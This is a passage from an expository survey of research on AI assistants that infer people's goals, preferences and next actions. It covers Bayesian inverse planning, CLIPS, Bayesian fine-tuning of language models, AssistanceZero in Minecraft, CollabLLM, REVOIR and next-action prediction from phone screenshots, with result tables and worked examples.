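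They tested the method on six kinds of problem, including one in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. After a tenth of the actions, the true word was always among the most likely, but on average it was tied with five others. After all the actions, a single word was almost always in the lead. This took an optimal planner about 20 to 35 minutes per problem on the computers of the time. A fast, rough planner took under a minute, but even with every action observed it put the true word in the lead in only 73% of problems. Planning software generated all the behaviour in these tests, so they show that the calculation works when the agent being observed really does plan.

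Researchers are still working out how to use this calculation in assistants. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, combine it with a helper that picks up keys and opens doors in a grid. The person may change plans whenever a door opens or someone takes a key, so the helper then replans too, starting from its latest belief about the person's goal. In their illustrative example, the probability the helper assigns to the true goal rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 after a few steps, and opening a door shortens the person's route from 17 steps to 11. Shen and colleagues also note that a helper may predict someone better by staying close to them, but may be more useful somewhere else.

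### Adding what the person says

An assistant can learn much of a person's goal from one sentence, which is faster than watching them, but people leave out what they expect the listener to work out. If Ines puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", she wants three of each, though she didn't say how many.

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) built a model that combines a person's actions and words to infer their goal. The model uses what an outside observer would see as a person and a robot work together in a maze, along with the person's opening instruction. The researchers also asked 120 people to judge the same scenes, half of them without the instruction. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and instructions led to faster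 and more certain inferences.

In the next version, the assistant does the calculation. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, called CLIPS. Its model of the person rests on two assumptions.

The first simplification is that the person plans for both of them. For each goal, a *joint plan* gives a probability to every pair of actions, one for the person and one for the assistant. The probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula, using the cost of reaching the goal together. The person does their own part and expects the assistant to do the rest, so the assistant doesn't have to model what the person thinks the assistant is thinking.

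The second assumption is that an instruction is a partial summary of the joint plan. In the model, the person looks some way ahead in the plan, picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as fetching a key or unlocking a door, and puts a few of them, chosen at random, into words. If the person says "Can you pass me the red key?" and there are three red keys in the maze, the assistant can work out which one is meant by finding the plans that would include the requested action and fit what the person has done so far.

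CLIPS uses a language model only to estimate how likely a speaker would be to express a given command in exactly the words the person used. The model's prompt contains the command in the planner's notation and some examples. CLIPS adds up these probabilities for every command a plan could have produced, weighting each by how likely the plan was to produce that command. CLIPS doesn't need the language model to identify the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older OpenAI models, including one with 6.7 billion parameters, because those models spread their probabilities more widely.

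The full update for a goal $g$ and joint plan $\pi$ is

$$b'(g,\pi)\;\propto\;b(g,\pi)\,P(u\mid s,\pi)\,P(a_U\mid s,\pi),$$

where $u$ is what the person said, if anything, and $a_U$ is what they did. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the plans it still considers possible. In one maze, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. One of them leads to both of the gems that the person might want, so CLIPS unlocks that one without having settled which gem it is.

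### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

The assistant rightly leaves its own action out of the update, even though the joint plan assigns that action a probability. An outside observer should include it, because both players' moves are evidence about the plan they share.

Suppose Ines has one of two equally likely goals and needs help with only the first. The joint plan has the assistant stand still with probability 0.1 if she has the first goal and 0.9 if she has the second. The assistant stands still for one step because it isn't sure yet which goal she has. If it counted its own inaction as evidence, the probability of the second goal would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and to 0.99 after another idle step. The assistant would then have a reason to keep doing nothing, although Ines had given it no information.

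The error is to treat the assistant's choice as if it came from Ines's plan. The assistant chose to stand still by its own rule, before it knew her goal, so the choice can't be evidence of that goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues express this with the "do" notation from the study of cause and effect, which distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. The assistant should still update on what Ines does in response, such as looking round and waiting for it to move.

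### How well did CLIPS work?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in a simulated household. In the mazes, the person wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors. The household problems have 6 to 12 possible goals, such as laying a table or gathering ingredients for a stew. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the person's words or only their actions, and with an assistant that took the instruction literally. Plan lengths in the table are relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26% longer.

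| Method | Mazes: probability given to the true goal | Mazes: plan length | Household: probability given to the true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal instruction | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – | – | – |

Nobody could reach 1.00 on the true goal, because in some problems the evidence fits several goals equally well. Spreading the probability evenly over four gems would give 0.25, so the actions alone helped very little in the mazes. This is partly because the researchers often ended the problems before the person had done much to distinguish one goal from the others, so the result doesn't show that actions are generally weak evidence.

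The 100 human raters each saw 15 of the maze problems and picked the gems the person might be after and the help the robot should give. CLIPS's answers correlated with the average rating at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help. The typical individual rater agreed with that average less closely, at 0.85 and 0.87. CLIPS was also more accurate than the average rater at choosing the best help.

The plan lengths are weaker evidence because the researchers measured them with a simulated person who behaved as CLIPS assumes people do. The simulated person followed a joint plan towards the true goal unless the assistant was clearly not doing so. A real person who never thought about what the assistant might do would fit the model less well.

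The researchers also gave the maze problems to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. It received the last frame of each animation and no worked examples. It gave the true goal a probability of 0.29, and its goal inferences had a correlation of only 0.10 with the human ratings, the worst of any method. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4V several times, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

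The list of goals is still a limit. CLIPS goes through every combination of goal, human-model setting and command that could lie behind a sentence. In the mazes, four gems and four versions of how much each player minds each kind of work make 16 combinations, not counting different values of $\beta$. Each combination needs its own plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this no longer works once there are enough goals, plans and commands. An assistant that reads Ines's mail would soon have more than 12 possible goals to consider.

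They propose keeping a limited sample of likely goals and revising it as evidence arrives, perhaps with a language model suggesting candidates. But Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the goals on the list. If Ines is walking west to a pharmacy that the assistant never listed, the assistant still gives the office a probability of 0.98 after two blocks.

### From one goal to lasting preferences

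*Preference inference* estimates a person's lasting preferences, including what they would give up for them, instead of the goal of a single trip. Suppose Ines can take a train at six for €40 or one at seven for €60, and she takes the later one. The assistant learns that an extra hour of sleep is worth at least €20 to her. A week later the later train costs €35 more and she takes the early one, which puts the value between €20 and €35. Her goal was Porto both times, so it couldn't have explained the difference. If she sometimes chooses carelessly, these limits become soft, and the assistant can use the Boltzmann model with her preferences in place of the goal. (Choices may not be enough to settle what someone prefers, because an odd choice can be a taste or a mistake.)

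Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a flight-booking game around this difference. In the first round, a user describes which of three flights they want, for example "the flight with the most stops". An assistant that only follows instructions can book that flight. In later rounds the flights are new, and the assistant must either guess the user's favourite or ask the user for another description. It can guess well only if it has learned something from earlier rounds about why the user chose those flights.

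### How well do language models update their beliefs about a user?

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned this game into a test of belief updating. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the simulated user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A user's preferences are four weights $\theta_k$, and the value of a flight $o$ is

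$$U(o,\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\theta_k\,o_k.$$

Each weight has five possible values, from a strong preference for less to a strong preference for more. That gives 624 possible users, excluding the one with no preferences. With so few possibilities, an ordinary program can apply Bayes' rule exactly, and this program is the benchmark for the language models. After each round, the researchers tested the recommendations on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

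Most models hardly improved after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds helped much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further in two ways. One set of training examples showed an assistant that always recommended the right flight. The other showed the Bayesian program's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds because the program still has little information about the user.

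| Who recommends | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

The model learned more from the Bayesian guesses than from the right answers. The right answer in round one depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, so a model can't learn from it how to use evidence. The Bayesian guess, however, is always the best conclusion from what the user has shown so far.

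The skill carried over to tasks the models had not trained on. The Bayesian-trained Gemma was 66% accurate on hotel recommendations, compared with 37% for the original. On a shopping task with real products, where an exact Bayesian program would be very hard to write, it was 73% accurate, compared with 54% for the original.

The results with 500 human users were less clear-cut. The original models did well after a single round but still didn't improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute the strong start to people's fairly predictable tastes, such as a liking for cheap flights, which make "everyone wants the cheapest option" a decent guess. The Bayesian-trained models did improve from round to round, but they clearly beat the originals only in some model families. All of the systems were less accurate with people than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match their stated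 preferences. The exact program also lost its lead to the Bayesian-trained language models. For an assistant, much of the value of inference may therefore lie in noticing where Ines differs from most people.

Forming a belief about the user is a separate skill from acting on it. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from those ratings. Those flights were generally better than the ones the models recommended themselves.

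Two studies from 2026 examine this gap more closely. Both use models from around 2024, which are much weaker than those in current assistants, so the exact scores will not carry over. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models a series of film ratings from an unknown user who belonged to one of four types. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably make them better at predicting how the user would rate another film. The models also updated their estimates by the wrong amount. When estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, small models stayed too close to one half, and large ones often moved too far towards certainty.

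An assistant that learns about people by talking to them may also become biased towards them. Samanta and colleagues had models judge social conflicts described in Reddit posts. Models that discussed the conflict with a simulated version of the poster favoured the poster more than models that only read the same evidence.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) returned to the flight task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* and examined the internals of the trained models. The Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses chose the same flight as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on right answers. When it chose a different flight, it also showed a clearer preference for the program's second choice over its third than the other model did.

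The researchers then used simple statistical readouts of the models' internal activity to estimate what each had inferred about the user. Both models carried usable information about the user's preferences, but the Bayesian-trained one carried more. The model trained on right answers also didn't use all the information it had. When Tsvilodub and colleagues copied the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into it, its choices moved closer to the Bayesian program's but still matched them less often than the Bayesian-trained model's did. The rest of the gap came from how the model turned its beliefs into a recommendation.

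## Does planning with a model of the person help more than imitating or reacting?

An accurate belief about Ines helps her only if the assistant uses it to give better help. Researchers have therefore tested whether a human model improves the help by comparing assistants that plan with one against simpler assistants. Some of the simpler assistants treat the person as a copy of themselves, some imitate people, and some are chatbots trained only to give a good next reply.

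### Overcooked

A program that practises chess or Go against itself can learn to beat people because an opponent's mistakes only help it, but in shared work a partner's mistakes hurt both sides. To test how this difference affects this kind of practice, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a reward that both receive.

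Some of their agents learned by playing with copies of themselves, and another learned by playing with a human model, a small network trained on recorded games to imitate people. The researchers had only about 16 games per kitchen, and they kept half of them to train a second network that stood in for people in the tests. When playing with this stand-in, the agent that had practised with a human model did much better than the self-trained agents. An agent that only imitated people usually performed between these two levels.

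The self-trained agents had learned habits that people didn't share. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into their partner until the partner gave way.

With 60 real players the effect was weaker. The agent trained with the human model did better in three of the five layouts and about as well as the best rival in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning to work around the self-trained agents. A planner that relied directly on the imitation model did well when the model matched its partner exactly, but got stuck in loops when paired with the stand-in.

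They acknowledge another possible explanation, that an erratic practice partner makes an agent more robust whether or not it resembles a person. Later work gives this some support. In the user study from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on many different ways of sharing the work scored higher with people in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did. But variety helps only if it covers what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with varied partners that all made onion soup. When its human partner preferred tomatoes, it kept adding onions and ruined the soup.

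### A house that only the person can see

In the original Overcooked experiments, both cooks knew the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues hid the goal from the assistant in a Minecraft game where it helps a person build a house out of blocks on a small grid. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the site and what the person does. The two can't talk. Both earn a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one. The houses come from a collection that people had built freely, and the tests use houses the assistant has never seen.

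The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error that doesn't separately predict the goal or the person. A simulated person placed or broke 203 blocks with the PPO assistant and 200 alone, so the assistant didn't help. After the researchers adjusted the network and the rewards, the person placed or broke 191 blocks with it. They attribute the weak results to the assistant having to learn both what the person wants and what to do about it from the same noisy score. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing.

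AssistanceZero separates the two problems. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. A single neural network reads everything that has happened so far and gives four outputs:

- a *policy*, which gives a probability for each move the assistant could make;
- a *value*, which estimates the future points from the present situation;
- a *goal prediction*, which gives, for every position on the grid, the probability of each type of block in the finished house;
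- a *prediction of the person's next action*.

AlphaZero has only the first two. It chooses moves by tree search, which means trying out many possible continuations and keeping track of which first moves turned out well. In Go, the program knows the rules and can tell who won. In the building game it doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so the search uses the two extra outputs to fill the gaps. Each continuation runs as follows:

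1. The search picks a move for the assistant, favouring moves that the policy suggests or that did well in earlier continuations.
2. It draws a move for the person at random from the predicted next actions.
3. It works out what the site would look like after both moves, and scores them using the goal prediction.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined yet, where the value output estimates the points still to come.
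5. It adds up the points and credits them to the moves that led there.

The score in the third step is an average over the possible houses $\theta$:

$$\hat R(h,a_U,a_A)=\sum_{\theta}\hat p(\theta\mid h')\,R(s,a_U,a_A;\theta)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history with the two new moves added. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that an empty spot should hold a stone block and a 30% chance that it should stay empty. Placing a stone there gains $0.7-0.3=0.4$ points on average. If the chances are even, the average gain is zero, and the assistant does better to work elsewhere or watch a little longer.

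During training, AssistanceZero runs 100 of these continuations for each move. The network learns to choose the moves that did best in the search and to predict the actual houses and human actions. The resulting assistant cut the simulated person's work from 200 blocks to 158, whereas PPO had failed to help the same simulated person.

The search made no difference after training. When the researchers switched it off and let the policy output choose every move, the person still needed 158. An assistant can therefore benefit from planning with a human model during training, without planning explicitly while it works with someone. It keeps what it learned about people because all four outputs share most of the network.

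### Copying the person, copying a helper, or complementing the person

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained by methods common in today's AI. One learned to predict a builder's next move from 10,000 simulated games, without seeing the blueprint, and made that move itself when it was confident enough. This is roughly how code-completion tools work. Another had the same training, then learned to imitate an experienced Minecraft player who had helped people build. All the assistants worked with a simulated person that resembled real players more closely than the one in the PPO tests.

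| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90% |
| Predicts and copies the person's moves | 240 | 2% | 90% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 90% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 93% |

The copier was trained to predict people but hardly helped them, partly because it acted only when it was confident of their next move, which it rarely was without the blueprint. A better forecast would not solve the whole problem, because people often need the least help with the move they are about to make. In the example of the cost estimate and the contract, an assistant that copied Ines's most likely first move would also start the estimate, which is the slowest choice. The same forecast helps if the assistant uses it to choose the contract instead.

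Discussing code completion, Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant's actions should complement the user's instead of just predicting or replacing them. AssistanceZero's search can find such actions because it simulates both players. If the person is likely to place the next block in a wall, the assistant helps little by placing it for them and can help more by working on the roof. One behaviour it learned in training was to complete the roof while the person built another part of the house.

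The comparison favours AssistanceZero in two ways. It was tested with the same simulated person it had trained with, and the imitator had only nine recorded sessions with an expert helper to learn from, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of them. With thousands of sessions, the imitator might also have learned to complement people, as the expert presumably did. The researchers also left out a step that chatbot developers usually take next, training on human ratings of the assistant's responses, because people would struggle to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, by itself.

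The study with real players deals with the first of these problems. Sixteen people each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Nobody told them which helper they had. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Helper | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Imitator | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
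| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The human helper had no access to the blueprint either, so the difference between 3.1 and 4.0 suggests that a builder's actions contain more useful information than AssistanceZero could use.

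### Which human model makes the best assistant?

AssistanceZero needs a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. Two had access to the blueprint and were trained to score as many points as possible, with no data from people. Three imitated people and differed only in whether their data came from people building alone, with a helper, or both. The other three combined imitation with tree search: the imitation model suggested human-like moves, and the search favoured those that made progress on the house. All the human data came from 18 recorded games by five people.

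The researchers used cross-entropy to measure how well each model predicted people's actions. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people did. They also compared how fast each model built a house alone. The table includes both reward-only models and, for the other two kinds, the versions that used all 18 games.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
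|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The models that optimized only for reward built far faster than people and predicted them poorly. This raises doubts about inverse planning, because the PPO model was a version of the Boltzmann-rational model. People building a house can choose among many equally good next blocks, and a model of an efficient builder doesn't predict which one they will pick.

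The imitation model predicted the next move best, but its small errors added up over a game, and it finished much less of the house than people did. Adding planning made its predictions slightly worse but brought its pace close to that of real players.

The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-only models produced the worst. The model that best predicted the next move was therefore not the best one to train with. An assistant also needs a partner that behaves like a person over a whole game. This also matters because, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), what an assistant learns from one action depends on the person's entire policy.

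The human model doesn't have to be very accurate. If the scores use natural logarithms, a score of 1.98 means the model typically gave a person's actual next move a probability of about 14%, but an assistant trained with that model still helped real players.

### Does better goal inference lead to better help?

The Minecraft comparison changes several things at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from inferring the goal. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent experiment that changes only how the goal is inferred. It trained small language models to list several goals a person might have, with a probability for each, based on the person's actions and without being told the true goals. Training rewarded them when the listed goals made the observed actions likely, as in inverse planning, and added a bonus for keeping more than one possibility open. A separate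 planner then used the list to decide how to help.

Twelve people carried out four tasks in a simulated household, such as setting a table. When an untrained model with 4 billion parameters supplied the planner with goals, they finished 2.6% faster than they did alone. With a trained version of the same model, they finished 19.7% faster. With Google's much larger Gemini-3-Flash, which had no special training, they finished 23.4% faster, which was not significantly different from the result with the trained small model. The planner was the same each time, so the difference between 2.6% and 19.7% comes from better beliefs about what people were trying to do.

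In tests with simulated people, goal inference helped less when the model changed its guesses too often or settled on one goal too soon. In a simpler task about bringing two coloured blocks together, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash provided no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. When Zhang and colleagues trained their household model to give only its single best guess, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 10.3%.

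### Looking ahead in a conversation

Chatbots mostly learn from ratings of their next reply, which favours answering at once over finding out what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, scored replies by what happens afterwards. During training, a second language model plays a user with a particular goal. For each reply that the assistant might give, the two models carry on the conversation for a few turns, several times over, and the reply's score is the average result:

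$$\text{score}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid h,m)}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $f$ a simulated continuation and $g$ the user's goal. $R^*$ rates the whole conversation. It rewards task success, subtracts points for how much the user has to read and write, and adds a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and drops common words, which the user never asked for. The trained model first asks about details like these. A language model judging only the helpfulness of each reply preferred the one with code. When the scoring included two or three simulated turns of further conversation, the question scored much higher because it led to code that passed the tests.

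Training with a score that looked ahead worked better than training with any score based on the immediate reply, including one that combined the same components as $R^*$. Wu and colleagues found that looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit for a reasonable amount of computing. On maths problems, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy of 12.5% when prompted to ask questions and 16.5% after their training.

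They then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Telling the original model to ask questions was not a good substitute, because people spent longer with that version and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". One user of the trained model also had to repeat information, and on a separate set of questions that model asked for clarification in about 28% of cases that were already clear, compared with about 10% for the original.

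The user study shows that the training as a whole helped people, but the evidence that looking ahead was the important part comes only from simulated users. As with AssistanceZero, the simulation happens during training, and the finished assistant replies without it.

This is already close to an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the same arrangement for training language models, in which chat messages are the moves, one language model plays the person, and another judges whether the task got done. The simulated user is then the human model, so the result depends on how lifelike that user is. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), models only told to play a user tend to drift away from how real users behave.

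### Simulating the user's answer before replying

Without such training, chatbots tend to act too soon. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models vague requests such as "I need something to keep him busy", from a simulated user who wanted one particular toy excavator. The models could ask questions for as long as they liked before committing, but they ranked the right task first among 15 candidates only 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. People in the same setting did so 48% of the time. GPT-5.4 usually committed within two turns. Further training on the task improved a small model, but it still did worse than people.

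Dai and colleagues ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, but more reasoning might not have led the models to ask more questions. Another 2026 study found that it made models ask even fewer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, attribute this to models using the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of checking whether they have understood the request.

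Their own system, REVOIR, plays an assistance game in conversation and simulates the user as it goes. It keeps a few weighted guesses about what the user means. For each question it might ask, it simulates the answer a user with each meaning would give and estimates how much that answer would improve its help. It does the same for acting at once and being corrected afterwards. It asks only if asking is still the better option after subtracting the trouble to the user. If Ines asks for "a room near the station" and Porto has two stations, REVOIR would have good reason to ask before paying for a non-refundable room. If the booking is free to cancel and she is sure to check it, a guess may take less of her time than a question.

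In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences after seeing examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a question-answering task with GPT-5.4-mini, a version of REVOIR that chose questions only to reduce its uncertainty, whether or not the answers would change its help, was about as accurate as the standard version but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a test with a smaller model, where users could correct wrong answers, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections.

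Language models played the users in these tests, but REVOIR planned with a different model of the user from the one it was tested with. This was a harder test than the simulated Minecraft games, where AssistanceZero worked with the same partner it had trained with. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested REVOIR with real users, and it plans only one question or correction ahead.

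## How accurately can a person's next actions be predicted?

The human model behind AssistanceZero typically assigned a probability of about 14% to a builder's next move, even in a game with one task on a small grid. An assistant on Ines's phone would have to predict her next action from among everything she might do with the phone.

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *next-action prediction*. Given a person's last $k$ actions and some screenshots, a system predicts the next $h$ actions. Each action is a short description such as "snoozes alarm". In the paper's experiments, $k$ is 16, $h$ is 8 and an action lasts about 15 seconds on average, so the system uses roughly four minutes of activity to predict the next two.

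The measured accuracy of a forecast depends on how finely the labels describe the actions. *SERUM* (2026), a study of user modelling, reports results for a simple program that guesses a person's next intention from the current one. On a video labelled "pizza", with 43 possible intentions, the program was never right. Merging similar labels into 13 raised its accuracy to 53%. But coarser labels also make blind guessing easier, and the accuracy of always choosing the most common label rose from 6% to 32%. In another video, with only two possible actions, both methods were right every time.

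Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. A forecaster that predicts each action correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, gets eight in a row right only 43% of the time. But a distant forecast can be easy if it is coarse. Ines's assistant can predict weeks ahead that she will take the seven o'clock train on the first Monday of the month, yet be unable to predict which app she will open in five minutes.

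In narrow tasks, a person's actions can be described exactly. In a spreadsheet, for example, an action is an operation on particular cells. *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026) mainly scores a program by the share of the user's actions it saves. If accepting the program's predictions cuts a job from 50 steps to 40, the score is 20%.

### A month of phone use

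The most detailed evidence on everyday phone use comes from LongNAP, a system built by Shaikh and colleagues. They took 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 adults in the United States, covering 28 days in 2021 and about 1,800 hours of use. Asking people to write down everything they did would have been impractical, so the researchers built NAPsack, a pipeline that uses an image-reading model to describe each action. It produced about 360,000 descriptions.

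These descriptions contain errors. In a check on three ten-minute computer recordings, a language model rated their similarity to human-corrected versions at 0.70 out of 1 when NAPsack could also use keyboard and mouse records, and 0.60 when it couldn't. The phone data had no such records. A perfect forecast could therefore lose points because the description it was scored against was wrong.

LongNAP builds on a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters. It makes and learns from a forecast as follows:

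1. It reads the recent actions and writes a short note on what may be going on.
2. It uses the note to search a memory of the person's earlier actions and its own earlier reasoning about them.
3. It revises its reasoning in light of what it finds, and predicts the next eight actions.
4. During training, a language model acting as judge compares the prediction with what the person then did and gives a score from 0 to 1, which serves as the reward.
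5. LongNAP makes four attempts each time, and the reasoning behind the best one goes into the memory.

In the paper's example, a researcher has just opened the reviews of their submission. The system first predicts that they may revise it. Its memory contains earlier notes that this person puts off writing, likes to use Slack and shares work among colleagues. Its final prediction is that they will look through their experiment results, open Slack and message their co-authors. Nobody has to label the right answer, because the system can compare its prediction with what the person does next.

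Shaikh and colleagues tested this in two ways. For *known users*, they trained a separate model on each person's first two weeks and tested it on that person's fourth week. For *new users*, they trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, whose earlier actions it could look up. The table gives average similarity scores.

| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP's base model, trained to imitate the recorded actions | 0.21 | 0.17 |
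| Gemini 3.0 Flash, shown relevant past actions | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 0.26 |

LongNAP outperformed Gemini by a large margin for known users and by a small margin for new ones, though not for two of the five new users. In tests on five known users, removing LongNAP's reasoning lowered its score from 0.38 to 0.30, and removing its memory search lowered the score to 0.32.

People also differed in how predictable they were. For one participant, who used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, LongNAP scored 0.46 and Gemini 0.42. For another, who looked at houses by day and switched between social media apps at night, LongNAP scored 0.39 and Gemini 0.24. Training on a person's own data helped more with the second participant, whose habits were varied but regular.

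The judge that scored the tests also supplied the reward in training, which favours LongNAP over systems that never trained with that judge. Two of the researchers therefore compared predictions themselves, and LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons. Longer training might raise the scores, because the researchers ran out of budget before all the models had stopped improving.

### What counts as a correct forecast?

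Shaikh and colleagues counted a predicted sequence as a success if it scored at least 0.5. By that standard, 17.1% of LongNAP's predictions succeeded. When it made 20 predictions for the same moment, at least one succeeded 36.3% of the time.

The researchers' scored examples show what 0.5 means. They wrote the predictions in the last two rows by hand to illustrate the upper part of the scale.

| Score | What the person did | Prediction |
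|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Clicked eight price markers on a map of homes | Scrolled around the map, clicked a marker, set a price filter and opened a listing |
| 0.42 | Went back and forth between a cricket match and a work dashboard | Stayed with the cricket match |
| 0.52 | The same | Watched the match, looked at the dashboard, then went to YouTube for another video and its comments |
| 0.78 | Clicked eight price markers on a map of homes | Clicked eight price markers, five of them correct |

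The threshold is lenient. The prediction that scored 0.52 passes, even though its steps include reading YouTube comments when the person was actually back at work. An assistant that carried out the eight predicted steps for them would have done several things they never meant to do.

The prediction that scored 0.20 fails, but it would have been good enough for an assistant that only wanted to have some suitable listings ready. The score measures how closely a prediction resembles what happened, and an assistant needs to know whether the prediction is close enough for a particular use. (Whether the person would want help with what they were about to do is a separate matter.)

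### Knowing when to trust a forecast

An assistant can still use predictions that are often wrong if it can identify which ones are likely to be right. Shaikh and colleagues estimated LongNAP's confidence by having it make 20 predictions for the same moment, counting closer agreement as higher confidence. Among the most confident tenth of predictions, 25.9% succeeded, compared with 10.3% at the low end of confidence.

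This ranks forecasts from more to less reliable but doesn't give the probability that any one of them is right. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. Ines's assistant needs roughly calibrated forecasts to book the hotel, because the non-refundable room is the better choice only if she is more than 80% likely to go.

Errors in either direction cost money. If the true probability is 0.9 but the assistant believes it is 0.7, it books the cancellable room, which costs €90 on average, instead of the non-refundable room at €80. If the true probability is 0.6 but the assistant believes it is 0.9, it pays €80 for the non-refundable room when the cancellable one would have cost €60 on average.

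Confidence scores look better calibrated for statements about a person than for predictions of the person's next few clicks. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns screenshots or emails into plain statements about someone, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the software assigns full confidence to the statement that the person is invited to a wedding, but only 0.4 to the statement that they need to buy or rent a suit. As new evidence arrives, it looks up related statements and revises them. Each statement also ages at its own rate, since "is debugging a memory leak" goes out of date sooner than "is a PhD student".

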